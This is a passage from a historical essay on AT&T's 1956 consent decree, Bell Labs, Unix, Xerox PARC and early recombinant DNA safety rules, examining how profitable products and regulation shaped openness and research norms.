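- **Know-how.** Licensees based in the United States and free of foreign control could buy manufacturing drawings and specifications for equipment that Western Electric made for the telephone companies.
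- **Lines of business.** AT&T could offer only communications services whose charges the government regulated, apart from a few exceptions such as government work and advertising in telephone directories. Western Electric could make only the kinds of equipment that AT&T's own companies used, again with exceptions for the government.

The decree freed 7,820 patents, about 1.3% of all unexpired American patents. It also forced AT&T to sell Westrex, a film-sound business with 1955 sales of $16 million, the trade magazine Broadcasting Telecasting reported that week. But AT&T kept Western Electric, which the government had tried to separate from it.

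A House subcommittee investigated the deal and in 1959 called it "devoid of merit". One witness told Congress that it was useless to let a company make patented telephone equipment if nobody would buy it. Licensing therefore did little harm to AT&T's telephone business, because rivals had no customers. Outside telephones, the decree barred AT&T from competing anyway, and other companies built on its patents more than before. Investors seem to have liked the prospect of a settlement. AT&T's shares outperformed expectations by about 11% in early 1954, rising sharply in the month when company managers met the attorney general to discuss ending the case.

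### Belief, self-interest or legal pressure

AT&T's record before the lawsuit is the best evidence that legal pressure made it share its technology. The government accused it of using patents to shut out rivals, and about three years after the suit began, AT&T was offering licences to the transistor, its most important invention, on standard terms. Nagler and colleagues cite historians who think managers feared that expensive licences would draw attention to AT&T's market power. Watzinger and colleagues think the company would probably have been less generous without the suit. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, said the suit allowed an independent semiconductor industry to get started.

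Some of AT&T's conduct is hard to explain by fear of the antitrust suit alone. It taught foreign companies in 1952, although even the 1956 decree required it to share manufacturing drawings only with American ones. It also cut the royalty in 1953, after it had got the suit frozen and while it was lobbying to have the case dropped. If AT&T had shared its technology only to satisfy prosecutors, it could have raised the royalty once the danger receded. But the suit was still pending, so caution may have been enough to keep the royalty low.

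Self-interest explains this conduct better. Jack Morton, who led transistor development at Bell Labs, argued for sharing because AT&T, the world's largest user of switches and amplifiers, would benefit from other companies' improvements. The same argument appears in internal memos, but these were written a decade later, when sharing had already turned out well. AT&T's managers may also have regarded licensing as a condition of keeping the monopoly. According to Gertner, John Mayo, a later president of Bell Labs, thought they probably knew that competitors might use the labs' inventions against AT&T.

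Of AT&T's possible motives, a belief in openness for its own sake is the least supported by evidence. The hearing-aid waiver is the strongest sign of it, and that probably cost the company very little. Most likely, the lawsuit kept the price of the licences down, and AT&T taught the technology as well as licensing it because it hoped to learn from others. This is a judgment, since Watzinger and colleagues say that the historical records do not settle why Bell licensed the transistor.

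After 1956 the motive mattered much less, because other companies could enforce the licences. In 1980 a company that wanted to use AT&T's patents on modems, which send computer data over telephone lines, asked the court to set the royalty. The patent rule was still in effect 24 years after the judge signed it, though AT&T's managers by then had played no part in the original bargain.

### Unix

Ken Thompson and Dennis Ritchie of Bell Labs presented their first paper on Unix, an operating system (the software that runs a computer's basic functions), at a conference in November 1973. The 1956 decree kept AT&T out of the computer business, and AT&T licensed the Unix source code, which people can read and change, cheaply to universities. The decree's sharing rules covered patents and manufacturing drawings but did not mention software, so the ban on selling probably did more to bring about this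 licensing than the duty to share.

*Twenty Years of Berkeley Unix* (McKusick, 1999) is a first-hand account of what followed. The University of California, Berkeley, received a Unix tape in January 1974. When its computer kept crashing, Thompson had a student put the telephone into a modem so he could diagnose the fault from New Jersey. Thompson then spent a year teaching at Berkeley. In 1977 a graduate student, Bill Joy, began sending out free copies of Berkeley's additions, which became known as the Berkeley Software Distribution, or BSD.

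Bell Labs researchers stopped distributing Unix after version 32/V, which Berkeley had reworked by January 1979. A different group at AT&T managed later releases and concentrated on stable commercial products. McKusick writes that the Bell researchers could no longer serve as a clearing house for other people's improvements, so Berkeley took over that job, with money from the Defense Department's research agency starting in 1980. In 1981 AT&T objected to Berkeley's plan to call its next release 5BSD, because customers might confuse it with AT&T's commercial System V. Berkeley numbered it 4.1BSD instead.

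Unix was becoming a commercial product several years before the break-up of AT&T. The restriction in the 1956 decree was already weakening, because computers and telephones increasingly shared the same network. In 1980 the Federal Communications Commission decided that AT&T should offer computer terminals and data services through a separate subsidiary. The Justice Department objected that this would violate the decree, but Judge Biunno ruled in September 1981 that it would not. AT&T's managers could reasonably have expected more freedom.

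The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Modification of Final Judgment* (1982) replaced the 1956 decree. In 1984 AT&T gave up its local telephone companies and was free to sell computers and software. By then Berkeley's version of Unix was a serious competitor. 4.2BSD, released in August 1983, had more than 1,000 site licences within eighteen months, and most Unix vendors shipped it instead of System V because it had networking and a faster file system.

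Anyone who used Berkeley's version still needed an AT&T licence, because it contained AT&T code. By 1992 a source licence cost $100,000, according to a press report that year, *Unix pioneer ends BSD research*. Berkeley's programmers set out to remove the code. In 1989 they released their networking software separately, and in 1991, after eighteen months of rewriting, they released almost a whole system, with only six files still containing AT&T material, according to the Online Archive of California. A small company, Berkeley Software Design, then sold a finished version with source code for $1,000.

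Unix System Laboratories, which was 65% owned by AT&T, sued the small company in 1992 and then added the university to the case. Novell, a software company, bought Unix System Laboratories in 1993, and Novell's chief executive said he would rather compete in the market than in court. The two sides settled in January 1994. Berkeley removed three of the 18,000 files and added copyright notices to about 70 others, which could still be copied freely. It released the revised system, 4.4BSD-Lite, that June, and Unix System Laboratories promised not to sue anyone who built on it.

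Wayner (2002), in *Free For All*, calls the episode a story of greed and corporate power. The order of events suggests that AT&T shared Unix freely while it could not profit from it and stopped when it could. But Unix was never a breakout product for AT&T, which had telephone revenues of tens of billions of dollars and sold its Unix business only nine years after the break-up. The company closed the software because it hoped for income, long before it could have depended on any. A ban on sales can keep software open only while the ban lasts, whereas Berkeley's own code stayed open because its licence let anyone pass it on.

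### From AT&T to Nokia

Basic research at Bell Labs survived the end of AT&T's monopoly. *Inside Bell Labs* (Begley, 1988) found researchers who had never felt freer, although some laboratory heads and a prominent former manager saw major changes. In 1988, a stockholder complained about paying a scientist to study ants in Brazil.

The larger changes came in the early 1990s under Arno Penzias, a Nobel laureate who ran research. Managers took on responsibility for the company's technical needs, and about half the researchers joined projects with business units. The laboratory cut back work on superconductivity and robotics, and the physical sciences fell from about 80% of research to about 50% as software and networking grew. Scores of veterans resigned, and so many moved to one California campus that their former colleagues nicknamed it Bell Labs West.

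In September 1995 AT&T announced that it would split into three companies. The Los Angeles Times' *Restructuring Won't Affect Role of Research and Development Arm* reported analysts' predictions that Bell Labs would face no more cuts. Most of the laboratory went to Lucent Technologies, the new equipment company, in 1996, while roughly a quarter of the researchers stayed with AT&T. Two years later MIT Technology Review described a renaissance at Bell Labs. It had led the world in citations to its physical science papers from 1990 to 1997, with nearly 19,000 to IBM's 13,020. Nearly half the work of its 140-person physical research laboratory was aimed more than twenty years ahead.

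This recovery did not last. Lucent merged with the French company Alcatel in December 2006. *Bell Labs parent merges into communications giant* (Physics Today, 2007) put the remaining physical scientists at around 100, down from perhaps 400, or twice that by some people's recollection. *The bell tolls for Bell Labs* (Feder, 2008) reported that by October 2008 the company had closed its materials science group and a silicon workshop, and only a few scientists still did basic physics. Dick Slusher, who had worked there for 41 years, recalled that for the first 30 the rule was to do good physics. Later the company asked its scientists to see whether they could help the business, and finally to find projects that outsiders would fund.

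Gee Rittenhouse, the vice president of research, disagreed and said that about a fifth of the staff still did undirected research. Both men could have been right, because that research could have been in fields other than physics, such as networking or mathematics. Nokia now owns the laboratory, where several hundred scientists and engineers gathered in April 2025 for its hundredth anniversary.

| Date | Staff | Who is included | Source |
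|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 6,000 | Everybody; a third were scientists and engineers | Watzinger and colleagues |
| Late 1960s | About 15,000 | Researchers, technicians and support staff | Gertner (2026), in *What the Legendary Bell Labs Can Teach Us About Innovation* |
| Early 1980s | About 25,000 | Researchers, technicians and support staff | Gertner |
| 1995 | 6,500 | Scientists only; about 1,500 in basic research | Los Angeles Times |
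| 1998 | About 24,000 | Everybody; about 1,300 in research | MIT Technology Review |
| Early 2007 | 650–700 | Research, technology development and commercialization | Physics Today |
| 2008 | 850 | Staff; about 20% in undirected research | Feder |

These figures cover different groups, so the apparent fall from 24,000 to 700 in nine years overstates the loss of research. The fall from about 400 physical scientists to about 100 is a fairer comparison, though it relies on people's memories.

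### Why the laboratory worked, and why it shrank

Gertner, who wrote a history of Bell Labs, thinks its success depended on a combination of advantages. The telephone network kept producing hard problems, such as how to send a call from New York to London and then how to send a million a day. The monopoly funded the work generously and let researchers take their time. Bell engineers conceived of a cellular telephone network in the late 1940s and began testing one in Chicago only in the late 1970s. Kelly hired outstanding physicists during the Depression, when few other employers could afford them, and later mixed them with chemists, metallurgists and circuit experts. Western Electric could manufacture what the researchers invented, and the network could use it. Gertner considers this link to manufacturing and use perhaps the most important advantage, because researchers knew that a good idea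 would end up in a working system.

Bell Labs' research probably depended on both the monopoly's income and AT&T managers who wanted the research done. Anthony Tyson, an astrophysicist who spent 37 years at Bell Labs, believed it had declined continuously since the government broke up AT&T. Charles Townes, a Nobel laureate and former Bell Labs researcher, also thought the monopoly had allowed it to be different from other companies. But Gertner notes that telephone companies in other countries, many of them also monopolies, did not do this kind of research.

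The effects of competition are harder to separate from those of lost income, because AT&T faced both at once. Federico Capasso, who headed physical research at Bell Labs before leaving for Harvard in 2003, blamed global competition and said companies could no longer afford long-term research outside their own business. Companies that had never held a telephone monopoly were also cutting back basic research, which suggests that Capasso was at least partly right.

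A breakout product is the weakest explanation for the decline. AT&T had its very profitable telephone service before it founded Bell Labs, and research grew alongside that service for more than half a century. AT&T earned little from the transistor outside its own network because the decree kept it from selling the device on the open market. Lucent prospered, and its shares rose 430% in little more than two years after they went public in April 1996. But the laboratory had moved toward applied work before then, so Lucent's success cannot have caused that shift. That success may have kept the laboratory from shifting back, but it also funded Tyson's mapping of dark matter and a colleague's study of how slugs remember smells.

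Losing basic physics research was not clearly mission drift either. AT&T had set up Bell Labs to improve communications, and research on networks and optics still served that purpose in 2008. Fundamental physics had been a means to that end, although many of the scientists saw it as the lab's purpose. Publishing, a separate norm, may have suffered more. Louis Lanzerotti, a physicist who had worked at Bell Labs, complained in 2007 that industry was publishing less, so physicists elsewhere no longer knew which problems companies considered important.

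## Xerox PARC: a laboratory inside a company that already had its product

Xerox opened its Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) in California in 1970, eleven years after its breakout product, the office copier, went on sale. In PARC's first decade, its researchers built a personal computer with a mouse and overlapping windows, the Ethernet system for linking office computers, and the laser printer. The copier succeeded before PARC existed, so its success could not have corrupted the laboratory's original norms, but it did affect what Xerox did with the inventions. People often cite PARC as a laboratory that commerce spoiled because other companies made fortunes from several of its inventions.

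### The copier business

Xerox was a small company called Haloid when it developed its first great success, the Model 914 copier. Each machine cost about $2,000 to make, while a typical office copying machine sold for $300. Kodak, General Electric and IBM all declined to market it, according to Chesbrough and Rosenbloom's *The role of the business model in capturing value from innovation* (2002). Consultants advising IBM assumed that customers would have to buy the machine and concluded that it had no future in ordinary offices. Haloid launched it alone in September 1959 and leased it for $95 a month, plus 4 cents for each copy beyond the first 2,000.

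Customers turned out to make about 2,000 copies a day, or 40,000 in a month of 20 working days. That meant a monthly bill of $1,615, enough to cover a machine's manufacturing cost in under six weeks, not counting servicing. The company's revenue rose from $30 million to $2.5 billion by 1972.

Because Xerox earned money by the page, its managers wanted ever faster copiers and neglected slow, cheap ones. David Kearns, who later became chief executive, called a slow machine "money plucked out of our pocket".

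When growth began to slow at the end of the 1960s, the chief executive, Peter McColough, said Xerox would develop "the architecture of information". Xerox bought a computer manufacturer, Scientific Data Systems, for about a billion dollars. Jack Goldman, the head of research, recalled telling McColough that a company in the computer business needed a computer laboratory.

### A laboratory without a written charter

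Nobody, including the speechwriter whom McColough credited with the phrase, had defined "the architecture of information." In IEEE Spectrum's *Xerox Parc's Engineers on How They Invented the Future* (1985), former staff disagreed about what Xerox had hired them to do. Alan Kay, whose group created the Smalltalk programming language, remembered ten years of "blank-check funding" and no promise that Xerox would sell the results. Richard Shoup, who built an early computer painting system, thought PARC's work was supposed to affect Xerox's products within five years. Lampson, one of the designers of PARC's personal computer, writes that Xerox wanted a technical basis for office systems that it could later sell.

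Researchers chose their own projects, and a project went ahead if the person who proposed it could persuade enough colleagues to join. Xerox gave them generous budgets and few restrictions through the 1970s. Its managers had little reason to direct work so unrelated to copiers, as Aghion and colleagues' model would predict. The copier business began to matter to the researchers when they asked Xerox to sell what they had made.

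### The Alto and the laser printer

Chuck Thacker and Ed McCreight began building PARC's personal computer, the Alto, in November 1972 and had it running by the following April. By 1976 staff at PARC and other Xerox divisions were using about 200 of them, but that August Xerox rejected PARC's proposal for a mass-produced version. In 1977 PARC's researchers demonstrated their inventions to Xerox managers from around the world. Goldman thought the managers were impressed, but the company still could not bring the machines to market. It had no organization for turning PARC's prototypes into products until 1976.

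Xerox finally launched a descendant of the Alto, the Star, in 1981. Each workstation cost $16,995, and a three-person office needed more than $100,000 of equipment. Customers had to buy a complete system that accepted no other company's hardware or software. Xerox sold it much as it sold copiers, through its own sales force and mainly to large corporations. The journalist Michael Hiltzik writes in *Inside the 1979 Silicon Valley demo that made Apple what it is* that the Star failed partly because of its price, which could reach $250,000 for a full installation.

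The laser printer suited Xerox's existing way of doing business much better. Gary Starkweather conceived of it at Xerox's laboratory in Webster, New York, as a copier whose drum received its image from a laser. A manager in Webster doubted that anyone there would listen to him, so Goldman moved him to Palo Alto. After the printer's launch in 1977, its profits more than repaid the cost of PARC's first decade.

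Xerox nearly passed over the laser printer. In 1972 the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory invited bids for five laser printers. A Xerox executive refused to bid because the company might lose $150,000 over the contract if the printers broke down as often as copiers did, although early evidence already showed that printing caused much less wear. In 1974 a committee was leaning toward a rival technology until Goldman commandeered a plane and took two vice presidents to see PARC's printer.

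Two products are too few to show that fit with the copier business determined what happened to each. The Alto needed a market for office computers that barely existed in 1976, and Goldman fought for the printer. The Livermore decision is better evidence, because an executive rejected a printer based on copiers' repair records.

Xerox had good reason to fund research beyond copiers. The writer Malcolm Gladwell, quoted by the engineering history site ETHW, argues that Xerox saw the value of the laser printer only because it had also invented the personal computer. Without computers that could display well-designed pages, few people would have needed a machine to print them.

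### Did Xerox fumble the future?

In the standard account, *Fumbling the Future* (1988), the consultants Douglas Smith and Robert Alexander argued that Xerox invented the personal computer and then ignored it. Singer and Malkhi, in *The Greek Tragedy of Industrial Computing Research Labs*, summarize it as a failure on both sides, in which researchers would not make practical compromises and managers did not bridge the gap between the laboratory and the company.

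Hiltzik's *Dealers of Lightning* (1999) is more forgiving of Xerox. According to Salon's *The king of computer labs* (1999), Hiltzik thinks it unfair to blame a company of 125,000 people, organized around leasing copiers, for failing to sell computers. Retraining the sales force would have been expensive, whereas a small company such as Apple could stake everything on one idea. Xerox's existing business was also in trouble. According to MIT Technology Review's *Unbottled Lightning* (1999), a key copier patent expired, IBM and Japanese companies entered the copier market, and the purchase of Scientific Data Systems failed. Xerox had also accepted a consent decree requiring it to license its patents. Kearns later wrote that Xerox's share of copier installations fell from 80% to 13%.

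Hiltzik persuasively defends Xerox's managers, who had less money and attention to spare than the legend suggests. But his defence hardly changes the explanation of why they passed over the Alto, because in both accounts the copier business shaped what the company was able or willing to sell.

### The companies that left

Henry Chesbrough, a business scholar then at Harvard, identified 35 companies that took technology out of Xerox's research centres between 1979 and 1998. To count, a company had to meet three conditions:

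- Xerox researchers had worked on its technology for at least a year.
- At least one of those researchers had left to work there.
- It was a new legal entity, separate from Xerox.

The last condition excludes established companies such as Apple, which hired PARC staff and drew on their ideas, so the list understates how many people and ideas left the laboratory.

Chesbrough and Rosenbloom compared six of the 35 in detail.

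| Company | Founded | Product | How it reached customers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3Com | 1979 | Ethernet cards for IBM personal computers | Open standard, independent resellers | Worth about $17 billion in June 2000 |
| Metaphor | 1982 | Tools for searching company databases | Complete proprietary system, own sales force | Sold to IBM in 1991 for less than its investors had put in |
| Adobe | 1983 | PostScript, software that describes pages to printers | Licences to computer and printer makers | Worth over $15 billion in June 2000 |
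| SynOptics | 1985 | Fast Ethernet over wiring customers already had | Independent resellers | Commercial success |
| Documentum | 1990 | Software for managing documents | Ran on customers' existing equipment; Xerox's sales force helped at first | Worth $323 million after its first day of trading in 1996 |
| LiveWorks | 1992 | Linked electronic whiteboards | Complete system, partly through Xerox's sales force | Closed in 1997 after losing tens of millions of dollars |

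Xerox itself was worth about $13 billion in June 2000, though prices then were still close to the peak of the internet share boom.

Chesbrough and Rosenbloom argue that managers who have succeeded with one business model, meaning how a company creates value for customers and gets paid for it, learn which products make money and then find it hard to see value in a technology that would make money differently. The founders of the spin-offs had the same difficulty. Adobe at first planned to sell complete publishing systems, much as Xerox would have done, and changed course after Steve Jobs of Apple asked to license only its software.

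Xerox opened one PARC invention and kept another closed, in both cases because of the effect on its existing products. Robert Metcalfe, who co-invented Ethernet, left to found 3Com and obtained a non-exclusive licence to four patents for $1,000. Xerox agreed because it wanted Ethernet to link its printers and workstations with computers made by Digital Equipment Corporation. Charles Geschke and John Warnock asked Xerox to open Interpress, PARC's language for describing printed pages, in a similar way. Robert Adams, the head of the printing division, could not see how Xerox would make money by giving it away. After more than a year of argument, Geschke and Warnock left and founded Adobe.

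Chesbrough and Rosenbloom acknowledge that the comparison has limits. They picked the six spin-offs for variety, and they call their conclusion a conjecture because some spin-offs that tried new business models still failed. David Liddle, a founder of Metaphor, told them that a company in 1982 had to build the whole system. Documentum succeeded with Xerox's money and sales staff, which suggests that a spin-off did not have to break with Xerox completely, although Documentum's products did work with other companies' equipment.

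Chesbrough (2003), in *The governance and performance of Xerox's technology spin-off companies*, analysed all 35 spin-offs. Companies in which Xerox initially held a larger stake tended to do worse, as did those with a Xerox insider as chief executive. Those with more venture capitalists on their boards did better. Chesbrough attributes the weaker results to how Xerox managed the companies rather than to its shareholding. His interviews suggest that the companies Xerox managed looked for customers too close to Xerox's own business. But venture capitalists choose companies that already look promising, so part of the difference may have existed before they joined the boards.

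Xerox tried to hold on to its technology through an internal venture fund, which it set up in 1989 and replaced in 1996. Josh Lerner of Harvard estimated that the fund returned $219 million to Xerox, but strategy+business judged that it did little to move the company's own research to market. Xerox conceded that the technologies closest to a company's core business generally get the attention and money.

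### Visitors, publications and the Apple demonstrations

PARC was unusually open for a corporate laboratory, though it had no written norm of openness. In 1971 a visitor from Stanford's artificial intelligence laboratory wandered into a staff meeting and suggested a new reporting system, which Goldman praised, apparently without realizing that the visitor did not work for Xerox. About 2,000 people saw the Alto in 1975 alone, according to Stanford University's *The Xerox PARC Visit*. Lynn Conway of PARC and Carver Mead of the California Institute of Technology wrote a textbook on a simpler way to design computer chips, and by 1985 more than 100 universities were teaching the method.

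Sources differ on how much PARC's researchers published. The Stanford history describes them as publishing widely, while IEEE Spectrum found relatively few articles in the first five years. Both could be true if publishing picked up later.

Xerox tightened security after Rolling Stone portrayed PARC's researchers as long-haired rebels in 1972. David Thornburg, who worked there, recalled a warning that Xerox would shut the laboratory if it happened again. Staff began wearing badges around that time, and by 1975 a visiting artist found a guarded gate and access codes on the terminals. The immediate cause was embarrassment rather than fear of losing sales, and PARC remained less guarded than many corporate laboratories.

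PARC's most famous disclosure was part of a business deal. In April 1979 Steve Jobs offered to sell Xerox 100,000 pre-IPO Apple shares at $10.50 each if it showed him PARC's technology. PARC first gave Apple a limited demonstration of mostly public work, but Jobs complained and Xerox headquarters ordered a full one. Adele Goldberg, a developer of Smalltalk, objected to showing it to engineers who could copy it. Larry Tesler, who had nearly given up on persuading Xerox to sell PARC's work, saw no reason to hold back.

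Documents show that the Macintosh team was planning a graphical screen months before Apple's visit to PARC, contrary to the legend that Apple took the idea there in a single afternoon. Hiltzik (2011), in *The truth about Steve Jobs and Xerox PARC*, reports that the Apple programmer Bill Atkinson mainly gained confidence that the problems could be solved. Jef Raskin, who helped arrange the visits, explained in Stanford University's *Jef Raskin on PARC and the Macintosh* that he wanted Jobs to appreciate work already under way at Apple. Tesler joined Apple a few months later. He and many of the colleagues who left PARC in the early 1980s were frustrated at how slowly their work reached the public.

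### From division to nonprofit

Researchers at PARC did lose freedom, but only after the copier business had lost its dominance. William Spencer, who became PARC's director, tried to bring research closer to development and forced out Robert Taylor, who had recruited many of PARC's computer scientists. About a dozen researchers followed Taylor to Digital Equipment Corporation. By 1999, according to MIT Technology Review, PARC had much less freedom and concentrated on documents and on getting office technology to market. This change is the closest thing to mission drift at PARC, and a shortage of money explains it better than a breakout product does.

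Xerox made PARC a separate subsidiary in 2002. The Register (2010) reported that PARC's managers had looked for an outside investor, found that the search would take too long, and decided that PARC should support itself. Xerox stopped being PARC's biggest client in 2004. By 2010 PARC had revenue of $60 million, from clients, licences and government grants, and expenses of $58 million. Other companies could now commercialize work that Xerox did not want. This reduced the copier business's influence over PARC, though PARC now depended on what clients would pay for.

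In April 2023 Xerox gave PARC to SRI International, a nonprofit research institute. Steve Bandrowczak, Xerox's chief executive, said both organizations could now concentrate on their own strengths, which for Xerox meant printing, digital and IT services (WXXI News, *Xerox to donate PARC research facility to a nonprofit research institute*, 2023). Xerox recorded a $132 million charge for the gift. PARC is now SRI's Future Concepts division.

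### A filter without a broken promise

PARC is a poor example of mission drift. Its researchers worked on the architecture of information, as McColough had asked, and nobody has produced a charter that promised open publication or guaranteed that Xerox would sell the results. The case supports the narrower claim that a parent company with a very profitable product is likely to use the research that suits that product and leave the rest unused, and can do so without breaking any written rule.

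PARC's researchers could decide what to invent, but they had no right to control what Xerox sold or licensed. Geschke and Warnock gained that power over their next page-description language only by leaving to start a company. This lack of control would be easy to miss from inside a laboratory, where budgets, publications and freedom to choose projects might all look healthy. The same could happen at an AI laboratory with a rich parent.

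## Recombinant DNA: safety rules and open science in early biotechnology

Scientists make recombinant DNA by cutting DNA from different organisms and joining the pieces. A bacterium that receives it copies the new gene as it multiplies and may also make the gene's product, such as human insulin.

Biologists wrote safety rules for recombinant DNA before anyone had sold a product made with it, whereas Xerox PARC had made no written promise. By 1982 drug companies were selling the first such product. This is the closest historical parallel to a safety norm coming under pressure from a lucrative discovery. The early biotechnology companies also put pressure on a norm of openness, because biologists expected one another to publish.

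### The pause of 1974

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes how the microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned Berg to object, worried that the altered genes might end up in *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Berg dropped the experiment. Two years later Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) and Stanley Cohen of Stanford spliced genes in bacteria by a much easier method, which allowed many laboratories to do such work.

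In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore and nine colleagues, including Cohen and Boyer, published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments until somebody had assessed the hazards. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, every laboratory observed the pause. The drug company Eli Lilly, which dominated the American insulin market, also stopped its work until the scientists had met, as Irving Johnson of Lilly recalled in *Human insulin from recombinant DNA technology* (1983).

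About 150 people met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed to resume most experiments under precautions matched to the estimated risk. Physical containment depended on the design of the laboratory, which later rules graded from P1 to P4. Biological containment used weakened bacteria, and carriers for the new genes, that were unlikely to survive or spread outside the lab. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American biomedical research, adopted the conference's draft as interim rules the same day.

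The pause was a sacrifice for competitive scientists, but it lasted only about seven months, and nobody's salary yet depended on a product. The *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (1975) noted that the technique had no practical applications yet, though the conference organizers expected important ones. Even without much money at stake, the agreement weakened quickly. By early 1976, Donald Fredrickson, the director of NIH, thought scientists felt less bound by Asilomar. NIH issued formal guidelines on 23 June 1976. Two months earlier, Boyer and a young venture capitalist, Robert Swanson, had founded Genentech to make drugs with the new method.

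### Rules for grant holders

NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines* (1976) governed research that NIH supported. NIH had no legal power over laboratories it didn't fund, so its only real penalty was to withdraw a grant. Other federal agencies soon applied the guidelines to the research they funded, but a company spending its own money could ignore them.

Fredrickson's *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* reports that a committee of federal agencies concluded in 1977 that only a new law could bind everybody. Members introduced twelve bills in that Congress, but none reached a floor vote in either chamber. Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a paper for the US bioethics commission, gives several reasons. NIH had added nonscientists to its advisory committee, more scientists were coming to think the danger was small, researchers had cloned their first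 useful genes, and scientific societies lobbied hard against legislation.

Companies mostly said they would follow the guidelines anyway. The hardest question was scale, because the 1976 guidelines limited cultures of recombinant bacteria to ten litres and industrial fermentation tanks hold thousands. Any company that wanted to manufacture a drug therefore had a reason to ask NIH for an exemption, and the advisory committee began reviewing such requests in September 1979.

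Congress's Office of Technology Assessment examined the arrangement in 1981 and found it weak. The NIH committee had no expert on fermentation until January 1981. Under procedures adopted in September 1980, each company's own biosafety committee judged whether its plant met the standard. Government visitors could gather information but not order changes, and NIH could not penalize violations. Some people who objected to closed meetings stayed away when the NIH committee discussed trade secrets, so it lost their advice. In May 1979 its members had voted nine to six, with six abstentions, that the rules should be mandatory for institutions without NIH money, but Health Secretary Joseph Califano kept them voluntary. One member, the lawyer Patricia King, called voluntary compliance "the worst of all possible worlds" because it gave companies a stamp of approval with no authority behind it.

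The same study found no evidence that any company had broken the rules, but there was so little inspection that violations would probably have gone undetected. Companies also had good reasons to comply in those years, since a scandal might have revived the bills in Congress.

Patent licences gave NIH one indirect way to bind companies that took no grants. In 1978 it let universities go on patenting recombinant DNA inventions made with its money, on condition that companies licensing the patents followed the containment standards. The most important patents, Cohen and Boyer's, eventually had more than 200 licensees and earned Stanford and UCSF over $100 million, according to the US genome institute, NHGRI. But Stanford did not sell the first licences until 1981, by which time NIH had relaxed most of the standards.

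### The race for insulin

Diabetics then depended on insulin from the pancreases of cattle and pigs, so a bacterium that made human insulin would be worth a great deal. The main groups competing to produce one were Walter Gilbert's at Harvard, a UCSF group under William Rutter and Howard Goodman, and Genentech, which worked with chemists at the City of Hope hospital near Los Angeles.

To get a gene into a bacterium, scientists attach it to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy. Under the guidelines, the NIH director had to certify each plasmid. The UCSF group wanted to use a new one, pBR322, that Boyer's laboratory had designed. The NIH advisory committee had recommended approving it but wanted more data before the director certified it. Axel Ullrich, a German researcher six months into a job at UCSF, went ahead after hearing the recommendation described by telephone as NIH approval.

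| Date in 1977 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 15–17 January | NIH's advisory committee provisionally approves pBR322; Ullrich soon starts using it |
| 4 February | Ullrich and his colleagues learn that the director has not certified it |
| 1–2 March | An NIH official tells Goodman the same; Ullrich confirms that he has cloned the rat insulin gene |
| 9–15 March | Goodman discusses the work with Lilly and Genentech |
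| 19 March | Ullrich destroys the bacteria |
| 18 April | NIH certifies another plasmid, pMB9 |
| 9 May | The group submits its paper to *Science*, naming pMB9 as the plasmid |
| 7 July | NIH certifies pBR322 |
| 30 September | *Science* reports the breach |

Nobody disputes that the breach began as a mistake, but what followed is contested. When the University of California later sued Lilly over its insulin patent, a federal judge found in 1995 that the researchers had knowingly kept using pBR322 and its products after 4 February. The judge also found that they had kept purified DNA from the forbidden experiments and that the sequences in the *Science* paper came from that DNA. Lilly's expert on the source of the sequences was Gilbert, who had led the rival Harvard group, but one of the university's own experts agreed that one of the matches was very unlikely to be chance.

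The judge concluded that commercial interests drove the continued use. Goodman's notes of a call to Genentech on 15 March read: "Lay low. Not approved. Can't apply for patent yet." But the business conversations the judge cited began on 9 March, weeks after Ullrich started, so they can't explain the original breach. Cook-Deegan blames scientific rivalry, since researchers were working around the clock while the committee met four times a year. Money probably mattered most in the decision to keep the results and say little about them.

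The reporting system failed more clearly than the containment did. Rutter told NIH's deputy director about the breach by telephone in March, and he later testified that the call was meant to avoid creating a need for formal disclosure. The NIH office that oversaw the guidelines learned of the breach from a journalist in September. Neither UCSF nor NIH took further action. Cook-Deegan thinks that if the news had come out in the spring, while Congress was debating its bills, it might have led to a much stricter law.

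In 1997, an appeal court overturned part of the 1995 judgment, in an opinion published by Justia. It held that breaking NIH's rules had no bearing on whether the invention deserved a patent, so the breach could not make the patent unenforceable. The court did not clear the researchers, observing that they appeared to have used pBR322. The university still lost, because the patent described rat insulin but claimed far more. Under the ruling, a laboratory could break a safety rule, file earlier as a result, and not lose patent rights because of the breach.

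*DNA Violations* (The Harvard Crimson, 1977) reported that a Harvard group doing similar work was taking considerably longer. In 1978 the rules required the strictest containment for Gilbert's work on the human gene. Stephen Hall's *Invisible Frontiers* (1987) tells how the team followed the rules by flying to Porton Down, a British military laboratory, to do the experiment, and then discovered that stray rat DNA had ruined it.

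Genentech avoided the strictest rules, which applied to genes taken from human cells because these might carry unknown and harmful sequences. Its partners built the insulin gene from chemicals, using the hormone's known structure, and so faced much lighter requirements. This approach was legal, probably safer, and faster. The company announced human insulin in September 1978 and licensed it to Lilly. *Sources of Medical Technology* (1995) attributes Genentech's success partly to its goals, which differed from those of the university groups. The resulting drug, Humulin, was approved in 1982, and Junod (2007), the historian of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), identifies it as the world's first recombinant DNA drug.

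### An ordinance that reached companies

In the summer of 1976, residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, packed a hearing on Harvard's plans for a containment laboratory. One sign read "No recombination without representation!", according to Rice University's *From recombinant DNA to AI*. The city paused the riskier work and appointed a board of residents. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'* reports that after 75 hours of testimony, the board agreed unanimously that research could go on under rules slightly stricter than NIH's.

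The council passed those rules nine to nothing on 7 February 1977. City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) applied to all recombinant DNA experiments in the city, whoever paid for them. It banned work that needed more than P3 containment with weakened bacteria. Violators faced a fine of $200 a day, a small sum for a drug company, but the health commissioner could also close the building. If NIH lowered the containment for a type of experiment below the 1976 level, a city committee had to approve the lower level before anyone in Cambridge could use it.

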